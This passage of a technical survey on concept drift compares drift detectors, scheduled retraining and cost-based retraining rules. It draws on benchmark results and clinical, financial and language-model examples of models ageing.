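| ABCD | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.26 (0.50) | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.17 (0.28) |
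| ADWIN | 0.07 (0.24) | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.10 (0.34) | 0.05 (0.27) |
| DDM | 0.07 (0.89) | 0.04 (0.69) | 0.08 (0.89) | 0.06 (0.78) |

When labels were swapped gradually, about three quarters of SEED's and STEPD's alarms were false, as were about 95% of ADWIN's and DDM's. Cerqueira and colleagues compare false-alarm rates and delays only by rank. SEED ranked near the middle for false alarms, and ABCD ranked best among the detectors with competitive F1 scores.

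An error monitor can score low even when it works correctly. Feature filtering is pure virtual drift, which may leave the tree's error unchanged, but the benchmark still counts a miss if the monitor raises no alarm.

ABCD(X) monitors only inputs, so it failed completely on swapped labels, as theory predicts. Cerqueira and colleagues conclude that detectors that don't use labels do better when the features change, but ABCD(X) also missed nearly all of the drift created by feature filtering, which removes half of one feature's range.

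How well a detector works also depends on the classifier. On the electricity data with swapped labels, the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations of the error from its average, had an F1 of 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost. Only SEED scored higher with OzaBoost. The test's high score with OzaBoost is hard to reconcile with Cerqueira and colleagues' suggestion that it has fundamental limitations.

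Shuffling ensures that the injected drift is the only drift in the data, but it also removes daily and weekly cycles and the similarity between neighbouring observations. Most detectors are designed for independent observations, and shuffled data nearly meet that condition. In the original order, runs of similar errors could cause more false alarms, so the detectors may perform worse than these results suggest. The results also depend on every label arriving immediately.

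### An earlier test on one real stream

The stream with known drift times in Lukats and colleagues' benchmark belongs to INSECTS, a collection in which the task is to identify insects from sensor data. It contains five abrupt drifts in 52,848 observations. Lukats and colleagues found 61 publications related to detection without labels, and only ten described a suitable algorithm in enough detail to implement. They evaluated seven of these using the mean time ratio:

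MTR = (average time between false alarms / average detection delay) × (1 − share of drifts missed).

The table shows four of the detectors at their best settings. The accuracy is for a Hoeffding tree that restarted after each alarm, and the best accuracy may come from different settings than the other results.

| Detector | Observations between false alarms | Delay | Drifts missed | MTR | Best accuracy |
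|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | 20,664 | 92 | 60% | 104.6 | 65.6% |
| BNDM | 4,927 | 146 | 0% | 33.7 | 66.5% |
| SPLL | 5,185 | 133 | 20% | 31.2 | 65.6% |
| IBDD | 2,451 | 211 | 40% | 7.0 | 66.6% |

D3 missed three of the five drifts but still has by far the highest ratio, because its false alarms were rare. An operator who must not miss a change would prefer BNDM. The ratio is also undefined for a detector with fewer than two false alarms, so a perfect detector would have no score. All these figures are optimistic, because Lukats and colleagues chose the best settings on the same stream.

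On the only stream where both detection and accuracy could be measured, better drift detection did not reliably go with better predictions. IBDD had the highest accuracy of the seven detectors but the second-lowest MTR, a measure of detection quality. The correlation between MTR and accuracy across a detector's settings ranged from −0.47 to 0.47, depending on the detector.

For the other ten streams, Lukats and colleagues had to rely on indirect measures. Accuracy tended to rise with the number of alarms, up to a point. A proposed correction, lift-per-drift, divides the gain in accuracy by the number of alarms, but it favours detectors that raise few alarms. A detector that gains two percentage points from two alarms scores higher than one that gains ten points from 20.

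### Why repeating the last label works

Accuracy can mislead when successive labels tend to be the same, as they do in the electricity data. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), each label records whether the price is above its average over the previous 24 hours. That average moves little in half an hour, so a price well above it usually stays above it.

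Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a predictor that ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm, with alarms raised at random. With no alarms, it always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. With an alarm after every observation, it repeats the last label and is right 85% of the time. Between these extremes, more alarms mean higher accuracy, even though the alarms are unrelated to drift. If the labels were independent, constant alarms would lower the accuracy from 58% to 0.58² + 0.42², or 51%.

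In 2026, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl compared adaptive methods on this stream and ten others in *The Window Dilemma*. The table gives some of their results for electricity. The last column adds Kappa-Temporal, which *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* describes as a remedy. It is (p − p_last)/(1 − p_last), where p is a method's accuracy and p_last is the accuracy of repeating the last label.

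| Method | Accuracy | Kappa-Temporal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, never reset | 76.3% | −0.56 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by ADWIN | 82.3% | −0.16 |
| Naive Bayes, reset by DDM | 82.4% | −0.16 |
| Repeat the last label | 84.8% | 0 |
| Naive Bayes, reset every 60 observations | 86.3% | 0.10 |
| Adaptive random forest | 88.3% | 0.23 |

DDM's apparent benefit of 6.1 percentage points is smaller than the 10.0 gained by resetting the model every 30 hours, whatever the data. After a reset, naive Bayes learns mostly from the current run of labels, so it behaves partly like the rule that repeats the last label.

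Earlier studies drew stronger conclusions from such gains. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) inferred that the electricity and forest cover data benefit from drift handling because a model without it was less accurate. Both datasets may well contain drift, but they also have strongly dependent labels, and either could explain the gain in accuracy. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl identify the error as affirming the consequent. Even if finding drift always improved predictions, an improvement would not prove that a detector had found any.

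Random alarms also help, so the gain from frequent resets is not evidence that a detector chose the right moments. This holds even if long runs of the same label are themselves rapid drift, which frequent resets track. A single recorded stream isn't enough to tell whether a run reflects a changed concept or dependence between observations.

### Detectors, schedules and forests on 11 streams

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl paired two simple learners, naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree, with the drift detectors DDM, ADWIN, IBDD and two versions of D3, and reset the learner whenever the detector raised an alarm. They compared these pairs with resets on a fixed schedule and with ordinary random forests without drift detection. They regularly retrained one forest from scratch on only the latest batch of data, and another on all the data seen so far. The table gives accuracies in per cent for six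 of the streams.

| Stream | Hoeffding tree | Tree with DDM | Tree with scheduled resets | Forest, latest batch | Forest, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 80.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| INSECTS, abrupt | 54.9 | 60.5 | 40.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| INSECTS, incremental | 48.1 | 52.5 | 33.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Rialto | 27.3 | 41.5 | 53.9 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| NOAA weather | 72.6 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
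| Yoga | 54.6 | 54.6 | 52.5 | 62.9 | 79.0 |

DDM raised the Hoeffding tree's accuracy by more than four points on five of the 11 streams and changed it little on the rest. The best evidence for detectors comes from the two INSECTS streams, where drift is known to exist and repeating the last label does poorly. On both, DDM improved accuracy, while scheduled resets reduced it. The comparison puts scheduled resets at some disadvantage, however, because 60 observations between resets are very few for learning six classes from 33 features, and nobody tuned the interval.

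The choice of learner mattered more than the choice of detector. The adaptive random forest, which uses detectors to decide when to replace individual trees, had the best median rank. The Aggregated Mondrian Forest, which has no detector, and the forest retrained on all data were close behind.

The first two had an advantage because they learned from each label as soon as it arrived, while the ordinary forests waited for the next retraining. When Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl put all four on the same schedule, an ordinary forest was the most accurate on every stream. The adaptive forest's accuracy on the electricity data fell from 88.3% to 81.1%. Keeping all the data was best on eight streams. Forgetting old data was better on electricity and the two INSECTS streams, where successive labels depend on one another or drift is known to occur.

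These results show that a strong learner with regular retraining is hard to beat. Alarms might still help such a learner, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no ordinary forest retrained when a detector raises an alarm. Comparing that forest with the regularly retrained one would vary only the timing of retraining.

### Forgetting without a detector

Resetting a whole model after an alarm discards data that are still valid. To avoid this, Gower-Winter and Krempl proposed time-neutralising trees, which discard outdated data separately in each part of the input space. Like any decision tree, a time-neutralising tree repeatedly splits its training data by the feature that best separates the labels. At each step it also tests a split by arrival time, which it uses to select training data but not to make predictions. If time is more informative than every feature by a set margin,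 the tree divides that part of the data into periods and compares the labels in each older period with those in the latest one. It drops the periods that differ, keeps those that match, and continues to split by features.

Suppose a tree for the news filter has equal amounts of data from before and after the reader bought the house. The tree first splits the articles by topic. Of those on dwelling houses, 90% are relevant in the first period and 10% in the second. Splitting these articles by time yields 0.53 bits of information, which is above the margin of 0.2, so the tree drops the older ones. If the reader later sells the house and the old labels return, the next tree can use the data from the first period again.

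Gower-Winter and Krempl compared 15 kinds of single decision tree on their 24 streams. They retrained the batch trees, including their own, every 50 observations, while the Hoeffding trees learned from each label as soon as it arrived.

| Method | Mean rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Time-neutralising tree, last 500 observations | 4.79 |
| Time-neutralising tree, all data | 5.21 |
| Ordinary tree, last 500 observations | 5.21 |
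| Ordinary tree, all data | 7.02 |
| Hoeffding tree with D3 | 7.90 |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 8.22 |
| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | 8.69 |
| Hoeffding tree alone | 11.56 |

Detectors clearly helped the Hoeffding tree, but an ordinary tree with a sliding window did better. Time neutralising, which filters the training data, improved the windowed tree's results only a little. It helped much more on a synthetic stream with a constantly moving class boundary, where it raised a random forest's Cohen's kappa from 0.39 to 0.76. Kappa is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Gower-Winter and Krempl suspect that drift in many real streams rarely makes old and new labels conflict, which would also explain why old data helped in Hinder and colleagues' experiment.

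The method compares only label proportions, so it may keep outdated data when two equally common classes swap places within a region.

The Hoeffding trees did best on the electricity, forest cover and outdoor objects streams, where labels depend most strongly on earlier labels. When DDM and its tree could update only every 50 observations, their kappa fell from 0.61 to 0.45 on electricity, from 0.42 to 0.07 on forest cover and from 0.63 to 0.19 on outdoor objects. Much of their success therefore came from immediate access to the latest labels.

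### When the alarm is the purpose

One defense of detectors is that all these comparisons assume a prediction task with a steady supply of labels. Lukats and colleagues work with coastal observatories, whose sensors collect data continuously but not for a classification task. Scientists there want to know when the data change, and an accuracy figure can't replace that information.

The same applies to machinery. Suppose a worn bearing makes a pump vibrate more strongly. Retraining a model of the pump's normal behaviour every week would hide the fault, because the model would soon treat the stronger vibration as normal. A detector that compares new readings with those taken when the pump was healthy can prompt an engineer to inspect the pump. Where labels are expensive, an alarm can also indicate when to collect some, a use that Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledged but did not test.

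For these purposes, the quality of the alarms matters most, and it varies with the fault. ABCD(X) scored almost perfectly on permuted features, which suggests that a detector could easily notice if someone swapped the cables of several different sensors. Subtler changes are harder to detect. If a sensor reported once a minute and the INSECTS results carried over, BNDM would find every abrupt change after about two and a half hours, with a false alarm every three or four days. D3 would give a false alarm only once every two weeks but would miss three out of five changes.

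## When is it worth replacing an outdated model?

A better model may not be worth the expense of training it. Under a decision-based definition, a model is out of date when the expected cost of keeping it exceeds the expected cost of replacing it. Suppose a new model would prevent 100 errors a month at $20 each, and training, checking and deploying it would cost $10,000. Replacing the old model saves money only if the new one stays that much better for more than five months. A firm with ten times as many customers would recover the same expense in about two weeks.

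The definitions of algorithmic model drift and harmful shift take no account of this expense.

### Staleness cost

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) distinguishes labelled data from queries, the unlabelled inputs that need a prediction. The paper's example is a real estate firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If studio apartment prices change, a detector that monitors all sales may raise an alarm, but a new model would hardly improve the answers customers receive.

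They therefore give more weight to errors on data that resemble the queries. For a query q, labelled data D and a model M, the expected loss is

ψ(q,D,M) = (1/|D|) Σ_{(x,y)∈D} sim(q,x) ℓ(M,x,y),

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the loss. Let Ψ be the sum of ψ over all queries in a batch. The staleness cost at time t of a model trained at time t′ is

Ψ(Q_t, D_t, M_t′) − Ψ(Q_t, D_t′, M_t′).

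Both terms use the current queries and the old model, but the first uses current data and the second uses the data from the time of training. The subtraction matters when customers start to ask harder questions while the data stay the same. The model then makes errors more often, but the two terms are equal, so the staleness cost is zero, and retraining on the same data would not help.

The measure can be positive even when a new model would be no better. Suppose that, for the news filter, two articles have similarity 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. When the reader becomes choosier, ψ for an article on dwelling houses rises from 0.06 to 0.18, although no other rule based on the topic would do better. In the housing crisis, ψ rises from 0.06 to 0.08, although the filter is wrong about the same share of these articles as before. The second increase happens because the formula divides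 by the total number of observations, not just the number of similar ones.

The cost of retraining, κ, must also be measured in misclassified queries. If an operator would accept 30 extra misclassified queries to save one second of computing, a five-second training run has κ = 150.

### Three rules for retraining

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis propose three rules:

- **Threshold:** retrain when the current staleness cost reaches τ.
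- **Cumulative:** retrain when the sum of staleness costs since the last retraining reaches τ_cum.
- **Fixed interval:** retrain every φ batches, whatever the data.

When drift is steady, a fixed schedule, a threshold on the current staleness cost and a threshold on the cumulative staleness cost can all trigger retraining in the same weeks. If each retraining costs κ and the staleness cost grows by b each week, retraining every n weeks costs about κ/n + bn/2 per week, which is lowest at n = √(2κ/b). With κ = 10 and b = 1.25, the best interval is four weeks. A threshold of 5 on the current staleness cost, or 10 on the cumulative cost, would also trigger retraining every four weeks.

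Suppose the operator keeps these settings but the drift becomes uneven. Without retraining, the weekly staleness costs are 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 12, 12 and 12. A model trained in any of weeks 2 to 5 has no staleness cost through week 5 and a cost of 8 a week from week 6, while one trained in week 6 or later has none. As in Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's accounting, a week with retraining has no staleness cost.

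| Rule | Retrains in | Staleness | Retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, τ = 5 | Week 6 | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| Cumulative, τ_cum = 10 | Weeks 3 and 7 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Fixed interval, φ = 4 | Weeks 4 and 8 | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Never retrain | – | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | Weeks 2 and 6 | 3 | 20 | 23 |

The threshold rule never triggers retraining while the cost stays at 4, but it does so immediately when the cost jumps. The cumulative rule triggers retraining in response to the small, persistent cost, but this resets its sum just before the jump, so it responds to the jump a week late. The fixed schedule retrains the model two weeks before the jump and two weeks after it.

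Mahadevan and Mathioudakis chose each rule's settings using earlier data. They used dynamic programming to find the retraining schedule that was best in hindsight, and measured how much more each method cost than that schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Method | Electricity | Flight delays | Forest cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 8% | 6% | 26% |
| Cumulative | 40% | 5% | 28% |
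| Fixed interval | 64% | 5% | 38% |
| Never retrain | 17% | 141% | 189% |
| Retrain when ADWIN raises an alarm | 286% | 86% | 74% |
| Retrain when DDM raises an alarm | 157% | 100% | 57% |

The rules saved money mainly by retraining less. On electricity, the threshold rule retrained 2.4 times on average and was 68% accurate, while ADWIN led to 20 retrainings and 72% accuracy. On forest cover, the threshold rule was 66% accurate and ADWIN was 80% accurate. Averaged over all retraining costs, both detectors were at least as accurate as the threshold rule. On these three datasets, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's method was more accurate than the detectors only where retraining was cheap, although they write that it achieves better accuracy.

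### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that staleness cost assumes the task stays equally difficult. They minimise the total cost over a fixed number of future periods instead:

C = α × (number of retrainings) + Σ_t e(r_t, t).

Here e(i,j) is the expected error in period j of a model trained in period i, and r_t is the period in which the model was last trained. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. With α = 0.1, retraining breaks even if it lowers the error rate by two percentage points for five periods.

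A perfect decision would require the future errors of the current model and of models that nobody has trained yet. Regol and colleagues forecast both in four steps:

1. Train a model on each past period and record its error in that period and all later ones.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the error from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and summary statistics of the shift in the data.
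3. Turn each prediction into a probability distribution, to represent its uncertainty.
4. Estimate the distribution of total cost with and without retraining now, and choose the option with the lower 95% quantile.

The last step guards against bad outcomes. Suppose keeping the model has a median cost of 2.0 and a 95% quantile of 2.9, while retraining has a median of 2.1 and a 95% quantile of 2.5. The method retrains because that option has the lower 95% quantile, even though its median is slightly higher. In a separate comparison on six datasets, this cautious rule did better than a rule based on the median on five and slightly worse on the sixth, electricity.

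The main experiments covered electricity prices, flight delays, fake reviews, game reviews, wildlife photographs and two synthetic streams. The baselines were the three rules above and three drift detectors, each at two sensitivity settings. Averaged over a range of α, the forecasting method had the lowest cost on every dataset except flight delays, where the threshold rule had a slightly lower cost. The table shows the electricity results for two values of α.

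| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Accuracy | Cost | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 2.5 | 75% | 2.24 | 0.1 | 68% | 2.69 |
| Threshold rule | 0.3 | 66% | 2.73 | 0 | 65% | 2.78 |
| ADWIN, 5% level | 1.0 | 70% | 2.47 | 1.0 | 70% | 3.27 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 83% | 1.93 | 0 | 66% | 2.68 |

ADWIN does not use the price of retraining, so it behaves the same way at both prices. The forecasting method adjusts to the price, but when retraining was cheap it retrained less than half as often as the best schedule. The reported costs also exclude training the models used in the first step. An organisation that has kept its old models and data can reuse them, but others would have to pay to build up this history before saving anything.

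### Retraining as approximate Bayesian updating

In Bayesian inference, a model is a probability distribution over possible parameters, and every observation updates it. Such a model never needs retraining. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treats this as an ideal that organisations approximate by retraining from time to time. He calls the gap between the ideal, continuously updated belief and the deployed one "learning debt". His rule is to retrain when

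P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost.

The churn cost is the loss from retraining when nothing has changed, including the risk that the new version is worse. The bias cost is the loss from keeping the old model after a real change. The rule is to retrain when the expected loss from waiting, P(shift) × bias cost, exceeds the churn cost. This assumes that retraining incurs the same churn cost with or without a shift and removes the whole bias cost.

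Katz's main example is a travel company whose model has learned that customers make 60% of bookings at least 30 days before arrival. Travellers then start to book later, and that share falls to 40%. If 100 guests will eventually come, 40 of them now book early, and the model adds the usual 40 late bookings to forecast 80.

Katz gives no costs or probabilities for this example, but elsewhere he uses a churn cost of about $1,000 and a bias cost of $500 a day. If the next scheduled retraining is ten days away, the bias cost is $5,000 and the threshold is 20%. Suppose the company assigns a shift a prior probability of 5%, and then only 8 of 20 new bookings are early. That result is about 5 times as likely under the new pattern as under the old one, since (0.6/0.4)⁴ ≈ 5. By Bayes' rule, P(shift) rises to 21%, so under the rule the company should retrain.

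Whether this is good advice depends on how retraining changes the forecast. If the new model adopts the 40% in the latest sample, it has a 79% chance of being wrong. Its expected squared error is 0.79 × 0.2² = 0.032, compared with 0.21 × 0.2² = 0.008 for the old figure. A Bayesian forecast would move only from about 60% to 56%, with an expected squared error of 0.007. After 50 bookings with 20 early ones, the probability of a shift would be 75%, and 40% would be the better choice.

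The rule therefore works here only if the churn cost includes the likely harm from training on so few bookings. That harm depends on the sample size, so the churn cost can't be a single dollar figure for every retraining. P(shift) also doesn't identify the cause of the shift, since fewer early bookings could mean weaker demand for later dates rather than a change in when people book.

Katz also suggests training a small "shadow" model on recent data. If it clearly beats the deployed model, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the problem may be in the inputs or labels.

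### Loans, malware and fraud

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, replayed 1.35 million loans in chronological order. A model trained on loans from before 2010 predicted defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018 under four policies. The policies included recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but keeps the ranking of borrowers, and rolling retraining, which fits a new model each year to data from the previous three years. A triggered policy acts only when the inputs have drifted far enough and, in some cases, performance is also poor.

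The AUC in the table measures how well a model ranks defaulters above borrowers who repay. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates. Volatility is the average yearly change in AUC plus the average yearly change in calibration error. Retraining costs 5 units and recalibration costs 1.

| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
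| Static model | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Rolling retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration reduced the mean calibration error by about a quarter, almost as much as rolling retraining did, at a fifth of the cost. However, it couldn't improve the ranking. The triggered policy achieved about 60% of the gain in AUC with one retraining and two recalibrations. At the stated prices, these updates cost 7, so the reported cost of 12 probably includes the initial training, which the static model's cost leaves out.

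Rahman and Tabassum chose the trigger's drift thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, so a lender setting them in advance should expect worse results. The confidence intervals for volatility overlap. The simulation also treats each year's outcomes as known the following year, although a borrower who takes out a loan in December may default much later. The static model never received more data, so some of retraining's advantage may come from larger training sets.

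Retraining on schedule doesn't guarantee good performance. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) trained small decision trees to separate malware families from harmless files. They trained a new tree every two months and tested it on files from the next two months. Accuracy was about 98% for four families, but for a fifth, wacatac, it fell to 60% in the middle of the year. They did not test a tree without retraining, so their results don't show how much retraining helped.

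They also checked whether changes in the trees' rules predicted the next change in accuracy. One measure had a correlation of 0.8 for the wacatac family and −0.85 for cosmu, so the same alarm would have indicated opposite changes in accuracy. The correlations were more consistent when the trees distinguished two malware families from each other, averaging 0.42 for the best measure. In earlier work that Kalný and colleagues describe, retraining only after signs of drift needed about 40% fewer models than retraining on a fixed schedule and stayed within 0.5% of its accuracy.

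*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested an anomaly detector for fraud over four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained versions scored 6.4% to 9.5% higher but also declined. F1 fell most when the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers precision even if a detector recognises fraud equally well, so part of the decline may not be due to the model ageing. In two of the four periods, a model trained for a different period had a higher F1 than the one trained for that period.

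### How fast clinical models age

A hospital model can still rank patients well when its probabilities have become unreliable. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years at a children's hospital in Perth, Australia. The model estimates each emergency patient's probability of admission, and the sum forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. For example, patients with probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 together count as 1.2 beds.

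| Retraining interval | Mean AUC | Mean daily error in beds |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| One month | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| One year | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Between 2019 and 2024, the static model's AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, but its daily error rose from 2.7 to 10.6 beds at a hospital that admits about 38 emergency patients a day. With weekly retraining, the error in 2024 was 1.8 beds. Monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and needed a quarter of the computing. A training run took about five minutes on four graphics processors, so most of the work in frequent retraining is probably checking and approving each version.

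The pattern was different at a hospital for adults and children in the same city. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested it on the next six years. Without retraining, the model was off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining it every three or six months reduced the error to between 4.0 and 4.5 beds, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The error still grew over the years. Each new model learned from all earlier data, so recent changes had little weight.

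Both studies are simulations on old records. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, examined four systems in actual clinical use that nobody changed for 18 to 24 months. He measured the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and below 1 when predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUC before deployment | First six months | Later | Slope before deployment | First six months | Later |
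|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients. If laboratory results have started to arrive after the prediction, restoring the data feed may help more than retraining. Kopanitsa did not compare the systems with retrained versions, so his results show how the systems aged but not whether replacing them would have helped.

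A deliberate change in working practices can make a model useless much faster. In *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center*, models trained before a change in operations had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 on the latest data, worse than a random ranking. Models trained after the change reached 0.72 to 0.77. One of the old models reached 0.715 with additional inputs about the centre's operations, which was most of the improvement that retraining would have brought.

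*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) aims to reduce the need for retraining. Its method combines older models with limited current data to define a range of plausible future models, then trains a predictor to perform well across that range. On suicide-risk records from 2005 to 2021, the predictor stayed more stable through changes in diagnostic codes and the pandemic. Such planning seems uncommon, since a systematic review, *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, found signs that models in clinical use often lack an update strategy.

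### Language models and outdated facts

A language model learns from text written up to some date. If a country gets a new prime minister after that date, the model may still name the old one. P(Y|X) has changed for the question "Who is the prime minister?", so this is real drift in a small part of the input space. The answer to "Who was prime minister in 2020?" stays the same, because the date is part of the input.

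A model with an outdated fact can still perform as well as before on other tasks. With the same parameters and settings, it solves a fixed set of arithmetic problems equally well. Its average performance for users can also fall because they ask about new subjects, such as a programming language that appeared after training. This is virtual drift, in which the inputs move into a region the training data did not cover.

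A model's overall accuracy can change little even when many of its answers about changeable facts are outdated. Suppose 5% of questions concern facts that may change, and a fifth of the model's answers to them have become wrong. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, but accuracy on those questions falls by 20. A test with fixed answers would show no decline, so an evaluator needs a separate set of questions about such facts, with up-to-date answers.

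The remedies also differ in cost. Regol and colleagues give large language models as an example of models that are expensive to retrain. Supplying a current document with the question can correct a fact without changing the model, provided that the system finds the right document and the model uses it. That makes it reasonable to keep a model whose stored facts are old. Supplying a document is less likely to help when the model lacks a skill.

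### When retraining makes a model worse

A successful model can distort its own training data. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, study models whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If the warnings lead to treatment that prevents half of these cases, only 25 patients deteriorate. The model's precision then appears to drop from 50% to 25%, although its predictions are as good as before.

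A model retrained on these records would estimate a 25% risk for such patients. If it issues warnings only above 40%, it would not flag them, doctors might stop the treatment, and the risk would return to 50%. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes the same illusion with septic shock, where early treatment prevents the predicted fall in blood pressure, so the model seems to overestimate risk.

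Ansari and colleagues correct the precision by estimating what would have happened without the model:

precision without the model's influence = P(D|A) − CE/P(A).

Here D is the bad outcome, A is a warning, and CE is the change the model caused in the overall probability of D. In the example, CE is −25/1,000 = −0.025 and P(A) is 0.1, so the corrected precision is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. In the paper's simulations, the uncorrected precision had a relative error of about 65% when the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, while the corrected values stayed close to the truth. The method needs a sound estimate of the treatment's effect, and unrecorded differences between treated and untreated patients can distort that estimate.

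The choice of training data also matters. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study of feedback loops in healthcare that found retraining on the full history more robust than updating on recent data alone, probably because records from before deployment contain outcomes the model did not influence. But training on the full history also gives recent changes less weight, which may be why bed forecasts at the second Perth hospital got worse despite retraining.
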